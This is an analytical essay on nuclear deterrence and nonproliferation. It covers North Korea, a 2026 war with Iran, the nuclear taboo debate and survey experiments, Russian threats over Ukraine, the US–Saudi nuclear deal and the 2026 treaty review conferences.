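North Korea's threat of conventional retaliation worked in 1994, when the United States drew up plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon that was producing North Korea's plutonium. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. The defence secretary, William Perry, did not recommend the strike, and the United States and North Korea negotiated a freeze instead. North Korea may have had enough plutonium for a bomb or two,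 but the casualty estimate was for a conventional war.

The peace since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 is, on its own, weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war, because no major war had broken out in the 53 years between the Korean armistice and the test either. If the chance of a major war in those years had been 1 per cent a year and the bomb had not changed it, the chance of peace over the next 20 years would still have been 82 per cent.

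Iran offers a rough comparison, since it too relied on conventional threats. It could close the Strait of Hormuz and attack refineries and desalination plants around the Gulf, which DT Next likens to a nuclear deterrent. The United States and Israel attacked it anyway. This is some evidence that conventional threats are not always enough and that Kim's warheads give him extra protection. But the two cases differ in important ways. Closing a strait takes weeks to hurt anyone, while shells would land on Seoul in the first minutes of a war, and North Korea has defence treaties with China and, more recently, Russia. North Korea's artillery probably explains most of the peace before 2006 and a good deal of it since. Nuclear weapons matter most for deterring an invasion or an attempt to overthrow Kim, where an enemy might otherwise accept the damage to Seoul.

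### What the Iran war implies for the threat to end the regime

American officials have said for years that North Korea's government would not survive any use of nuclear weapons. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett 2026) questions whether the United States could carry out that threat. On the first day of the 2026 war, the United States struck about 1,000 targets in Iran and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. The two countries had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were and killed many of them, yet the government survived. Intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good, and under North Korea's 2022 law an attempt to kill them could set off an automatic nuclear strike.

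There are two good replies to this. First, the American threat against North Korea includes nuclear weapons, which nobody used on Iran. Second, although Iran's system of government survived, its ruler, Ali Khamenei, died on the first day. *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (Bucy, 2026) describes the whereabouts and physical condition of his son and successor, Mojtaba, as unknown. The survival of his government would do little to reassure a dictator who cares mainly about himself.

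Kim himself has drawn a different lesson, that he was right to keep his weapons. *Has Iran Learned the North Korea Lesson* (2026) quotes him saying so and agrees, contrasting the bombing of Iran with Washington's caution towards a nuclear-armed North Korea. This lesson is about preventing a war, while Bennett is concerned with what happens once one has started, so both can be right. In the invented example above, Khamenei's fate would raise Kim's estimate of the danger of waiting, and the survival of Iran's government might lower his estimate of the danger of firing. Each change makes early nuclear use more tempting in a war, though neither gives him a reason to start one. DT Next makes the related argument that earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear and military sites had left it room to hold back, but that a campaign to kill its leaders made extreme retaliation rational.

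### An exercise that ended in nuclear war

Garlauskas and colleagues tested the American threat in Guardian Tiger III, a three-day exercise with more than 100 participants from seven countries, mostly officials and officers. In the scenario, set in 2032, North Korea had made a limited attack on South Korean islands, and the fighting had escalated further than the North intended.

The team playing North Korea first sank a South Korean warship with a nuclear torpedo in international waters. The allies responded by destroying the Kim family's villas at Wonsan with conventional weapons, and made clear that they were not trying to kill Kim. They thought this was restrained, but the North Korean team found it more provocative than a nuclear strike on a ship or port would have been. It also took the response as a sign that the allies were afraid to use nuclear weapons. The North Korean team then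 set off a thermonuclear warhead over a disputed islet and put Osan air base out of action with a very small nuclear warhead.

Even then, after much debate, the American and South Korean players made only a limited strike with nuclear and conventional weapons and offered an ultimatum that would have left Kim in power, instead of carrying out the threat to end the regime. The North responded by destroying American aircraft at Kunsan with several tactical warheads, a response it saw as proportionate. When the allies finally attacked its nuclear command, they ended up fighting Chinese forces trying to impose a no-fly zone, and North Korea's pre-arranged retaliation began. In an earlier exercise in the series, according to Global Security Review's *A Nuclear Umbrella in Peril*, the United States did not respond with nuclear weapons, and Kim's regime survived.

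We cannot estimate how likely a nuclear attack is from an exercise like this. The organisers designed the scenario to give North Korea a plausible reason to use a nuclear weapon in every round, and American specialists played Kim's government. The exercise is better evidence about the allies, who did not know how they would respond. Kim could guess this, and might gamble that Washington would not risk an attack on Los Angeles to defend Seoul.

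Garlauskas and colleagues think the promise to end the regime may also bind the North Korean elite to Kim, because once North Korea had used a nuclear weapon they would all expect to share his fate. They propose threatening the people responsible instead, including officers who might hold orders to fire if they lose contact with their superiors. An officer who believed he would be spared for disobeying might hesitate. But he would have to hear the message in a country that jails people for listening to foreign broadcasts, and believe it while his family was still within Kim's reach.

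## Do states refrain from nuclear use out of fear or because it is thought wrong?

Fear of retaliation protects only countries that can strike back or have an ally willing to do it for them. Most countries lack this protection, and a nuclear-armed state could destroy their cities without losing any of its own. No state has done so since 1945. If governments have held back because they think nuclear use is wrong, that belief might keep protecting countries that have no other defence. But each government that gets the bomb would have to share the belief, or at least worry about offending people who do.

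In the terms used earlier, an attack is worthwhile if the gain, G, is larger than p × C, the chance of retaliation times the harm it would do. When the victim cannot retaliate, p is close to zero, so almost any gain would make an attack worthwhile. Even then, G may be so small that an attack is not worthwhile, because it includes only what conventional weapons could not have achieved. Nuclear use may also have other bad consequences for the attacker, N, such as lost allies, protests at home or the leader's own shame. A government then attacks only if G is larger than p × C + N. Scholars disagree about how big N is, what it consists of, and whether leaders consider it at all.

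### Wars against opponents without the bomb

The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald made the best-known case that states refrain from nuclear use partly because they think it is wrong. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), which she expanded into a book in 2007, she argued that a **nuclear taboo**, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, had helped to restrain American presidents. She started from wars that deterrence explains badly. Britain used no nuclear weapons against Argentina in the Falklands in 1982, and the Soviet Union used none to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Argentina, like China in Korea, was also willing to attack a nuclear-armed state, perhaps because it expected that state not to use its nuclear weapons.

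To find out why American leaders held back from using nuclear weapons, Tannenwald studied their memoirs and records of their private discussions. If only practical considerations mattered, officials would have talked only about things like targets, stockpiles and escalation. If a taboo existed, some would have mentioned it or called nuclear use simply wrong. In 1945 hardly anyone did. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon. The few officials with doubts had to argue against a decision that everyone else took for granted.

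The American government was more hesitant to use the bomb in 1950 than it had been in 1945. Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950 and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. The Soviet Union had the bomb but could do little to threaten the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against atomic weapons because they had too few, wanted to keep them for Europe and saw few good targets in Korea. Diplomats worried about foreign opinion, and a State Department official warned that the world saw the bomb as a "peculiar monster" and would react far worse to it than to conventional bombing that did the same damage. When President Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering atomic weapons, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

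President Eisenhower was keener to use atomic weapons. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand warheads, including small ones for the battlefield. In private meetings that spring, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the "tabu" on atomic weapons and discussed how to destroy it. This is some of Tannenwald's best evidence for the taboo, because men who wanted to be rid of a constraint had no reason to invent it. Even so, in May the National Security Council approved a plan to use atomic weapons against China if the armistice talks collapsed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so we don't know whether the taboo would have held.

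Vietnam is harder to explain by fear, because the United States accepted defeat by a country with no nuclear weapons. American leaders did fear that nuclear use would bring China into the war. But McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of nuclear retaliation had played very little part in American restraint. He also thought that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused.

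In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion only to propel metal projectiles, so the target would suffer conventional damage. The planners opposed them, even when he supposed that the explosion would take place inside the United States. They cannot have been objecting to the damage, although they may have feared the precedent as much as they disliked the act.

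President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his aides drew up Duck Hook, a plan for a huge escalation against North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on its supply routes. He cancelled it after mass antiwar protests that October.

By the Gulf War of 1991, top officials hardly discussed nuclear use. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, told the defence secretary not even to think about it. President George H. W. Bush decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. Asked about battlefield nuclear weapons, the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". But the United States could win this war without nuclear weapons, which makes the case weaker evidence that officials held back because they thought nuclear use was wrong. Tannenwald replies that American governments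 had developed conventional alternatives partly because of the stigma against nuclear weapons. She may be right, but the reply makes her theory hard to refute, because even a lack of military need for nuclear weapons then counts as evidence for the taboo.

### How the taboo works on a leader

Tannenwald thinks a taboo can restrain leaders who don't believe in it. Eisenhower and Nixon saw other people's disapproval as a reason not to use nuclear weapons, but in a desperate enough war they might have used them anyway. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, said he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy threatened to do exactly that. In 1997 he insisted that world opinion had played no part in his thinking, and that nuclear use in Vietnam would have been militarily undesirable and morally unacceptable.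 A leader who thinks this way does not compare G with N.

The taboo also shifts the burden of proof. In 1945 officials had to justify *not* using the bomb, and by 1965 Cohen found he had to justify even studying its use. Tannenwald noticed that the taboo can also make other kinds of destruction look acceptable, because it concentrates disapproval on nuclear weapons. In 1991 coalition bombing of Iraq's electricity and water systems led to many civilian deaths from disease and lack of medical care, but caused much less outrage than using a small nuclear weapon on troops in the desert would have.

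Whether leaders feel the taboo or only fear other people's reactions matters a great deal for new nuclear-armed states. Tannenwald studied only the United States, and she acknowledged that it may be an easy case because its leaders answer to voters. She suggested that Israel and Pakistan might respect the taboo only as a concession to others. In November 2023, the Israeli minister Amichai Eliyahu said in a radio interview that dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza was one of the possibilities. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended him from cabinet meetings but kept him as a minister, which fits Tannenwald's suggestion but does not prove it.

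The norm against nuclear use grew partly from pressure that some governments hardly feel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* gives much of the credit for the norm to grassroots antinuclear movements, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations. A ruler who jails protesters has less to fear from a movement at home. He might still worry about losing a foreign patron, but North Korea had been under heavy sanctions for years before its 2022 law allowed nuclear first use, so it had little goodwill left to lose.

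### Precedent and usefulness

In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, describes nuclear restraint as an informal norm that falls short of a taboo, because governments that uphold it still plan and threaten nuclear attacks. He argues that leaders respect the tradition mostly out of self-interest, since breaking it would ruin their country's reputation and set a precedent for others to follow. In his account, the tradition grows stronger with every year in which nobody uses the weapons.

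Paul's version is more worrying in one respect. A tradition that rests on an unbroken record would lose much of its force once somebody broke it, whereas a moral taboo could survive a violation, as people go on condemning murder after a murder. A precedent for nuclear use would also hurt some states more than others. The United States has the strongest conventional forces and would lose some of that advantage if nuclear weapons became ordinary, while a state with a weak army, such as Pakistan or North Korea, has less reason to mind. In a 2005 article, Tannenwald accepted that scholars who explain politics by self-interest could easily account for a taboo as a sensible convention about weapons that nobody can defend against.

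Other scholars doubt that the norm against nuclear use did much, because the gain from using nuclear weapons may have been small in every war since 1945. In 1967 four physicists working for the Pentagon, including Freeman Dyson, concluded that small nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage in Vietnam. They also warned that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side received such weapons in response.

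Tannenwald argues that moral views affect military judgments. In the Korean War, people who opposed nuclear use tended to report that there were no suitable targets, while those who favoured it reported plenty. In March 1951 a research group told General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, that there were many large targets but that his forces had almost no training in attacking them with nuclear weapons. She blames the lack of training partly on Truman's dislike of the bomb. This is plausible, although there was also a real shortage of bombs in 1950.

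If states refrain because nuclear weapons aren't useful enough, better weapons could end the restraint. A small, accurate warhead that destroyed a bunker and killed few civilians would be more useful. It might also weaken the moral objection to nuclear use, since people object to nuclear weapons largely because they kill indiscriminately. On McNamara's view, such a warhead would change very little.

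### What people tell survey researchers

Survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers, offer another way to separate these explanations. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked about 760 Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and about 1,000 civilians would die either way. When both strikes had a 90 per cent chance of success, 19 per cent preferred the nuclear one. That share was 39 per cent when the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance, and 51 per cent when it had a 45 per cent chance.

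Each group contained about 250 people, so each figure could be wrong by about six points, which is far too little to explain a rise from 19 to 51 per cent. Most people seemed to dislike nuclear weapons only until these were clearly more useful than conventional ones. *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post about the study, reports that even those who stayed with conventional weapons mostly worried about setting a dangerous precedent and gave moral objections less often. These results fit Paul's idea of a tradition better than Tannenwald's idea of a taboo.

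In a later experiment, Sagan and Valentino (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017) gave about 780 Americans a choice modelled on Truman's in 1945. In the story, Iran had attacked an American warship and an American invasion had stalled. Pressing on to Tehran would kill 20,000 Americans. The president could instead bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrender.

| Strike on Mashhad | Preferred it to the ground war |
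|---|---|
| Conventional bombing, 100,000 civilians killed | 67% |
| Nuclear strike, 100,000 killed | 56% |
| Nuclear strike, 2 million killed | 48% |

The 11-point difference between the two ways of killing 100,000 people roughly measures aversion to the nuclear weapon itself, but with about 200 people in each group, it is only a little larger than chance could produce. The National Interest reported that about 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered either nuclear strike, whatever their own preference. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that Americans' support for protecting civilians in war was "shallow and easily overcome".

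In another version of the story, the war could end through negotiation, with Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, keeping only a spiritual role. More than 40 per cent of respondents still preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* attributed this to a desire for vengeance.

People in other nuclear-armed democracies do not seem very different from Americans. In 2022 Sagan and Valentino, with Janina Dill of Oxford University, published surveys from Britain, France, Israel and the United States that found no firm taboo on nuclear use in any of the four countries. Schwartz (2024) examined an assumption found in American planning documents since 1950, that people would support nuclear use by their own government but condemn it by others. Experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, tested this assumption. Support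 was no lower when a friendly country carried out the attack than when the respondents' own government did, and between 37 and 54 per cent approved of the friendly country's attack. But the target had no nuclear weapons in any of these scenarios, so the Indian results do not show whether Indians would support a nuclear attack on Pakistan, which could retaliate.

Other research has found that opinions can shift either way. In an experiment summarised by the antiwar group World BEYOND War in *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, vivid details of what a nuclear strike does to people made Americans less willing to approve one. People with military experience supported conventional strikes more than others did, and nuclear strikes less.

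### What the surveys cannot tell us about leaders

These experiments weaken the claim that public revulsion would stop a president, but they are much weaker evidence about what a president would want to do. Tannenwald's theory relies on leaders' own convictions and foreign opinion as well as on voters, and leaders can misjudge voters. Nixon seems to have cancelled Duck Hook because of street protests, and a poll showing that half the country was willing to go along might not have changed his mind.

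The stories also leave out the debate that a real proposal for a strike would provoke. As Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* pointed out, foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a strike, and the imaginary Joint Chiefs in the Iran story gave no advice. In a 2018 study of declassified war games from the Cold War, the political scientist Reid Pauly found that American officials and officers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. They knew that nobody would really die, so their reluctance may have been habit or professional caution more than horror. But it suggests that presidents' advisers differ from survey respondents.

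*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online experiments that began in 2019 and used versions of the Iran scenario. It found no general human attitude to nuclear use. Answers depended heavily on the situation and the individual, and the paper cautions against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis will avoid nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* objects more broadly that the theory behind these surveys is too weak to explain past restraint or predict whether it will last.

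### Russian threats over Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine is a better test of why states refrain than any survey. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no ally that has promised to use them on its behalf. On 21 September 2022, after Ukrainian forces had driven the Russians back near Kharkiv, Vladimir Putin said he would use every means available to defend Russian territory and added, "this is not a bluff". Nine days later he announced that Russia had annexed four more Ukrainian regions, which expanded the territory he claimed as Russian.

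The American government took Putin seriously. According to Bunn's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026), US agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that he would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The journalists David Sanger and Bob Woodward reported similar estimates in books published in 2024, although Woodward linked his to the possibility that Russian troops would be encircled at Kherson, in southern Ukraine. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said there had been a genuine risk that autumn.

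The 50 per cent estimate applied only if Ukraine threatened Crimea. If the agencies had put the chance of that at, say, one in five, the overall risk would have been 10 per cent. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022 without using nuclear weapons, and Ukraine's ground forces never reached Crimea, so we can't check the estimate. Still, it shows that American intelligence analysts did not expect a taboo to restrain Putin reliably.

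Even so, Putin had reasons besides conscience not to use nuclear weapons. The American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned publicly of "catastrophic consequences" for Russia. Xi Jinping, whose country Russia needed as a trading partner, said on 4 November 2022 that the world should oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Later that month the leaders of the G20 group of large economies called such threats "inadmissible" in a declaration that Russia accepted. Paul would expect the tradition to work roughly this way, through the harm that nuclear use would do to Russia's relations with countries it depended on.

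The norm may also have made the American warning more credible. Washington had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, but it had said it would punish nuclear use because leaving it unpunished would set a precedent. If so, N and p × C are not separate, because other governments' disapproval makes retaliation more likely. A victim in a war that mattered less to Washington and Beijing might not get the same protection.

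In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Putin may have meant his nuclear threats only for a much worse defeat, or he may have been bluffing. Russia could also retake the territory with conventional forces, and it eventually did. But Putin's threats probably helped him by making the United States slower to send longer-range weapons to Ukraine.

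### Talk of nuclear use against Iran

The United States faced no nuclear opponent when it went to war with Iran in February 2026. On 7 April, President Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not accept his terms for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, according to NewsGhana's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons in Iran War, Citing Conventional Gains* (2026). He named no weapon in that sentence, and he suspended the bombing within hours, after Pakistani mediation.

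On 23 April a reporter asked Trump whether he would use a nuclear weapon. He called the question stupid and said no, both because American forces had already "decimated" Iran by conventional means and because "a nuclear weapon should never be allowed to be used by anybody" (NDTV Profit, *Will Trump Use Nuclear Weapon Against Iran?*, 2026). When the question came up again at the end of August, after new fighting, he asked why he should use one on an enemy he had already defeated (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*). In October he said, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to" (Political Wire, *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran*, 2026).

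Trump treated the question as absurd, much as officials did in 1991, which could be read as evidence of a taboo. But in these remarks he repeatedly said that nuclear weapons were unnecessary, and only in April did he add that nobody should ever use them. What a president tells reporters is also weak evidence of what he thinks. The United States still refuses to adopt a policy of no first use, so his statements do not bind him or his successors. Believing that nuclear weapons are unnecessary and believing that using them is wrong would lead to different decisions only if the United States were losing, as it was in Korea in late 1950, and Trump has not had to make that choice.

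## Why have only nine states kept nuclear weapons, and could that change?

Fear of retaliation and the nuclear taboo have had to restrain only a handful of governments, far fewer than people once expected. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, if India's 1974 test is enough to count it. There are nine today.

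People often cite this as a failed forecast, but Kennedy attached a condition. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and feared this spread "unless we are successful". Governments signed a partial test ban that August and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. The forecast may have failed because governments acted on the warning, although Kennedy may also have overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb. By the usual counts, about thirty states have explored building one and ten succeeded, including South Africa. To judge how much the number depended on deliberate effort, we have to look at why the others stopped.

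### What kept the number down

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to get them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate on disarmament. Inspections can also reassure a government that its neighbour isn't secretly building a bomb. Argentina and Brazil ran secret enrichment programmes under military rule. In 1991, with civilians back in power, they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants, and both later joined the NPT. The treaty probably gets too much credit, since many of its members never wanted the bomb. Iraq joined and still ran a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites in the 1980s.

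Extended deterrence reduced the demand for new arsenals. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a weapons programme after the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from the country in 1971. He ordered a French plant that could separate plutonium. American officials warned him that he was putting the whole alliance at risk, and he cancelled the order in early 1976. His interest reportedly revived when President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining ground troops. American protection gave Park a reason not to build a bomb and allowed Washington to pressure him by threatening to withdraw it.

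Taiwan had weaker protection but depended on American arms. It began weapons research after China's first test in 1964, and the United States made it close suspicious facilities in the 1970s. The work continued until January 1988, when Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute involved, fled to the United States with information about it. Washington then forced Taiwan to shut down the research reactor that could have supplied plutonium for a weapon.

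Washington and Moscow both pressed Ukraine to give up the nuclear warheads on its territory. Under a January 1994 deal, it received fuel for its power stations, American aid and assurances about its borders, and the last warheads left in 1996.

Cost mattered most where a country could have built a bomb without much outside help. Sweden started research in 1945 and had the scientists and reactors to continue. By the 1960s its officers had realised that nuclear weapons would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and the governing Social Democrats were divided over building them. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. Its leaders were willing to stop partly because they expected American help in a war, although Sweden was officially neutral.

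South Africa is the only state that built nuclear weapons itself and then gave them up. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and both, along with other governments, pressed South Africa to abandon the test. South Africa abandoned it but went on to build six bombs. F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after he became president in 1989. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, and he wanted to end his country's isolation. Many historians think he also did not want to leave the weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. Foreign pressure had delayed the programme, but ending it took a change in domestic politics and in the threats the country faced.

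### A group that outsiders helped to select

We don't know how twenty or thirty nuclear-armed states would behave, and the nine that exist are not a random sample. The political scientist Nicholas Miller has argued that American threats of sanctions worked mainly on countries that depended on the United States, and often early in a programme. The countries that went ahead anyway had less to lose from sanctions, or had a patron that tolerated their programmes. The United States tolerated Pakistan's programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

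This selection makes it hard to judge from the record whether restraint would hold if more states had the bomb. South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden are now stable democracies and might have looked after nuclear weapons better than some of the states that have them, so a wider spread could add careful owners. But outside powers also stopped Iraq and Libya, whose rulers worried almost everyone.

A world with twenty nuclear-armed states could come about only if alliances, inspections or sanctions had stopped working, and some of these also help to end crises. American officials could press India and Pakistan to stop fighting in 2025 because both governments still cared what Washington thought. The United States would have less influence in a crisis over states that had armed themselves because they no longer trusted it. Waltz's case for slow proliferation relied on states being patient as they learned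 to live with the bomb, but the slow pace owed much to American and Soviet policies that he thought unnecessary.

### A Saudi path to enrichment

In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, which has no nuclear weapons programme. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". He may have meant the threat mainly for Washington, but it is direct evidence against Waltz's 2012 prediction that an Iranian bomb would not set off a rush by other states to get their own.

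The agreement would let American companies build reactors in the kingdom for about 30 years. It also opens a way to enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most easily. The same machines can make reactor fuel or the core of a bomb. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the deal, has set out its terms:

- The two governments must first complete a two-year study and then agree in writing before any enrichment.
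- Enrichment would begin at no more than 5 per cent, and could rise to 20 per cent after a second study.
- The United States would not share the design of its centrifuges.
- Saudi Arabia does not have to accept the **Additional Protocol**, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to places a government has not declared.

The 20 per cent limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because a plant that reaches it has already removed nearly all the unwanted uranium-238. A thousand kilograms of natural uranium contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant lost none of that, the material would shrink to about 140 kilograms at 5 per cent, 36 kilograms at 20 per cent, and 8 kilograms at 90 per cent, the usual grade for weapons.

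Governments drew up the Additional Protocol in the 1990s in response to programmes like Iraq's. Instead of adopting it, Saudi Arabia has accepted IAEA inspections at 24 hours' notice, but only where it works with the United States. These inspections would help catch Saudi Arabia diverting material from an American-built plant, but would do much less to reveal a secret plant elsewhere. Centrifuges are also easier to hide than reactors.

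Supporters of the deal say that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to China or Russia, which ask for less. Both already cooperate with the kingdom on nuclear matters, but neither has so far supplied it with enrichment technology, as the Arms Control Association points out. A better argument is that an American-run plant would give Washington some influence over a programme it could not easily prevent. But that influence may not last. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

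On 23 July President Trump wrote that "there will be no enrichment of material" under the civil nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*. He also said the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. But the agreement he sent to Congress in August contains neither condition. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to come into force later that month. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could still obstruct it from January.

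Even if everything goes smoothly, the first study would not end until late 2028, and a plant would take years to build. The effect on other countries could come sooner. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its own 2009 agreement, according to Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). That agreement entitles the Emirates to ask for better terms if the United States gives them to another country in the region.

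### Guarantees from Pakistan, America and France

Saudi Arabia has also looked to Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, for protection. On 7 August 2026 the two countries signed the Makkah Defence Pact with Turkey. The pact treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all three, but their joint statement did not say what each would have to do, according to Prothom Alo's *Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Pakistan sign joint defence pact amid regional turmoil* (2026). It extends a Saudi–Pakistani agreement of September 2025, and Pakistani officials gave conflicting signals about whether that earlier agreement covered nuclear weapons. Doubts about American reliability were among the motives for the new pact, according to a New York Times report cited in The American Conservative's *Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan Sign Joint Defense Pact*.

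If Pakistan's protection were believable, it could reduce Saudi Arabia's need for its own bomb, as American protection did for South Korea. There is little evidence so far that it is. Iran struck Saudi Arabia repeatedly after the war began in February 2026, although the kingdom already had a defence pact with Pakistan. Pakistan needs its warheads to deter India, so few people in Tehran are likely to believe it would risk nuclear war over an attack on a Saudi refinery. Nuclear threats from any state also do little to deter missile and drone attacks on that scale.

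In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, 76 per cent of South Koreans favoured a national nuclear arsenal, but support drops sharply when pollsters mention sanctions or damage to the alliance with the United States. A 2024 survey of South Korean politicians, officials, scholars and business leaders by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington found only 34 per cent in favour. President Lee Jae-myung rejects the idea. His predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, raised it in January 2023, and within four months the United States had promised South Korea a larger voice in its nuclear planning, in return for South Korea reaffirming that it would stay in the NPT. Washington's concession to Yoon, after its earlier warnings to Park Chung-hee, may encourage others to raise the subject.

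Most Japanese still oppose having nuclear weapons, and since 1967 their governments have promised not to possess them, make them or allow them into the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has questioned the last promise, which could hinder American forces in a crisis. Japan keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, under inspection. That could be enough for about a thousand bombs, based on the IAEA's assumption that 8 kilograms could be enough for one. Japan would still have to design and test warheads, but the main obstacles are political, and those can change faster than industrial ones.

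France is offering its neighbours some protection of its own. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would add warheads to its arsenal, and that allies including Germany and Poland could take part in its nuclear exercises and host its nuclear-capable aircraft for limited periods. The French president would still decide whether to use the weapons. Allies who doubt American promises could doubt French ones too, and France has fewer than a tenth as many usable warheads as America. But France is closer and would have more to lose from a Russian victory in Europe. Macron's offer might persuade Germany and Poland not to seek their own weapons, though France's arsenal would be larger.

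### Two treaty conferences

The NPT's members review the treaty about every five years. In 2026 they met in New York from 27 April to 22 May and failed to agree on a final document for the third consecutive time. The United States and Iran argued throughout, with the Americans objecting to Iran's nuclear programme and the Iranians to the bombing of it. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the chairman did not say who had blocked consensus.

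Negotiators had removed much of the substance from the last draft before the talks failed. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the draft no longer mentioned Iran's "non-compliance" or North Korea's programme, and no longer directly called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure on the habit of letting a single regional dispute decide the outcome, as happened in 2015 and 2022.

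A failed review conference doesn't change any state's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which survived earlier failures in 1980, 1990 and 2005. Withdrawals would be more worrying. Only North Korea has left, but members need to give just three months' notice, and Iranian members of parliament have prepared bills to withdraw.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, held its first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December to draw up a plan for the next five years. The treaty has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). The conference president was Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, which once built nuclear weapons and now wants to abolish them. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. Neither have Japan, South Korea or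 any member of NATO, because they rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. The ban may strengthen the norm against nuclear use, but it does not legally bind the states that have nuclear weapons or their closest allies.

### Failed forecasts, weaker causes

Past warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons give us good reason to doubt the next one. The 15 or 20 nuclear states that Kennedy warned of never appeared, and neither did the German and Ukrainian arsenals that Mearsheimer wanted in 1993. No new state has acquired nuclear weapons since 2006. Building a bomb is also still difficult. Libya bought centrifuge parts from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network and gave up in 2003 with many of them still in their crates.

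Twenty years without a new nuclear-armed state are weaker evidence of a slowdown than they seem. Four states have built the bomb since the NPT came into force in 1970 (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), an average of one every 14 years. At a constant rate, there would be about a one in four chance of a gap this long.

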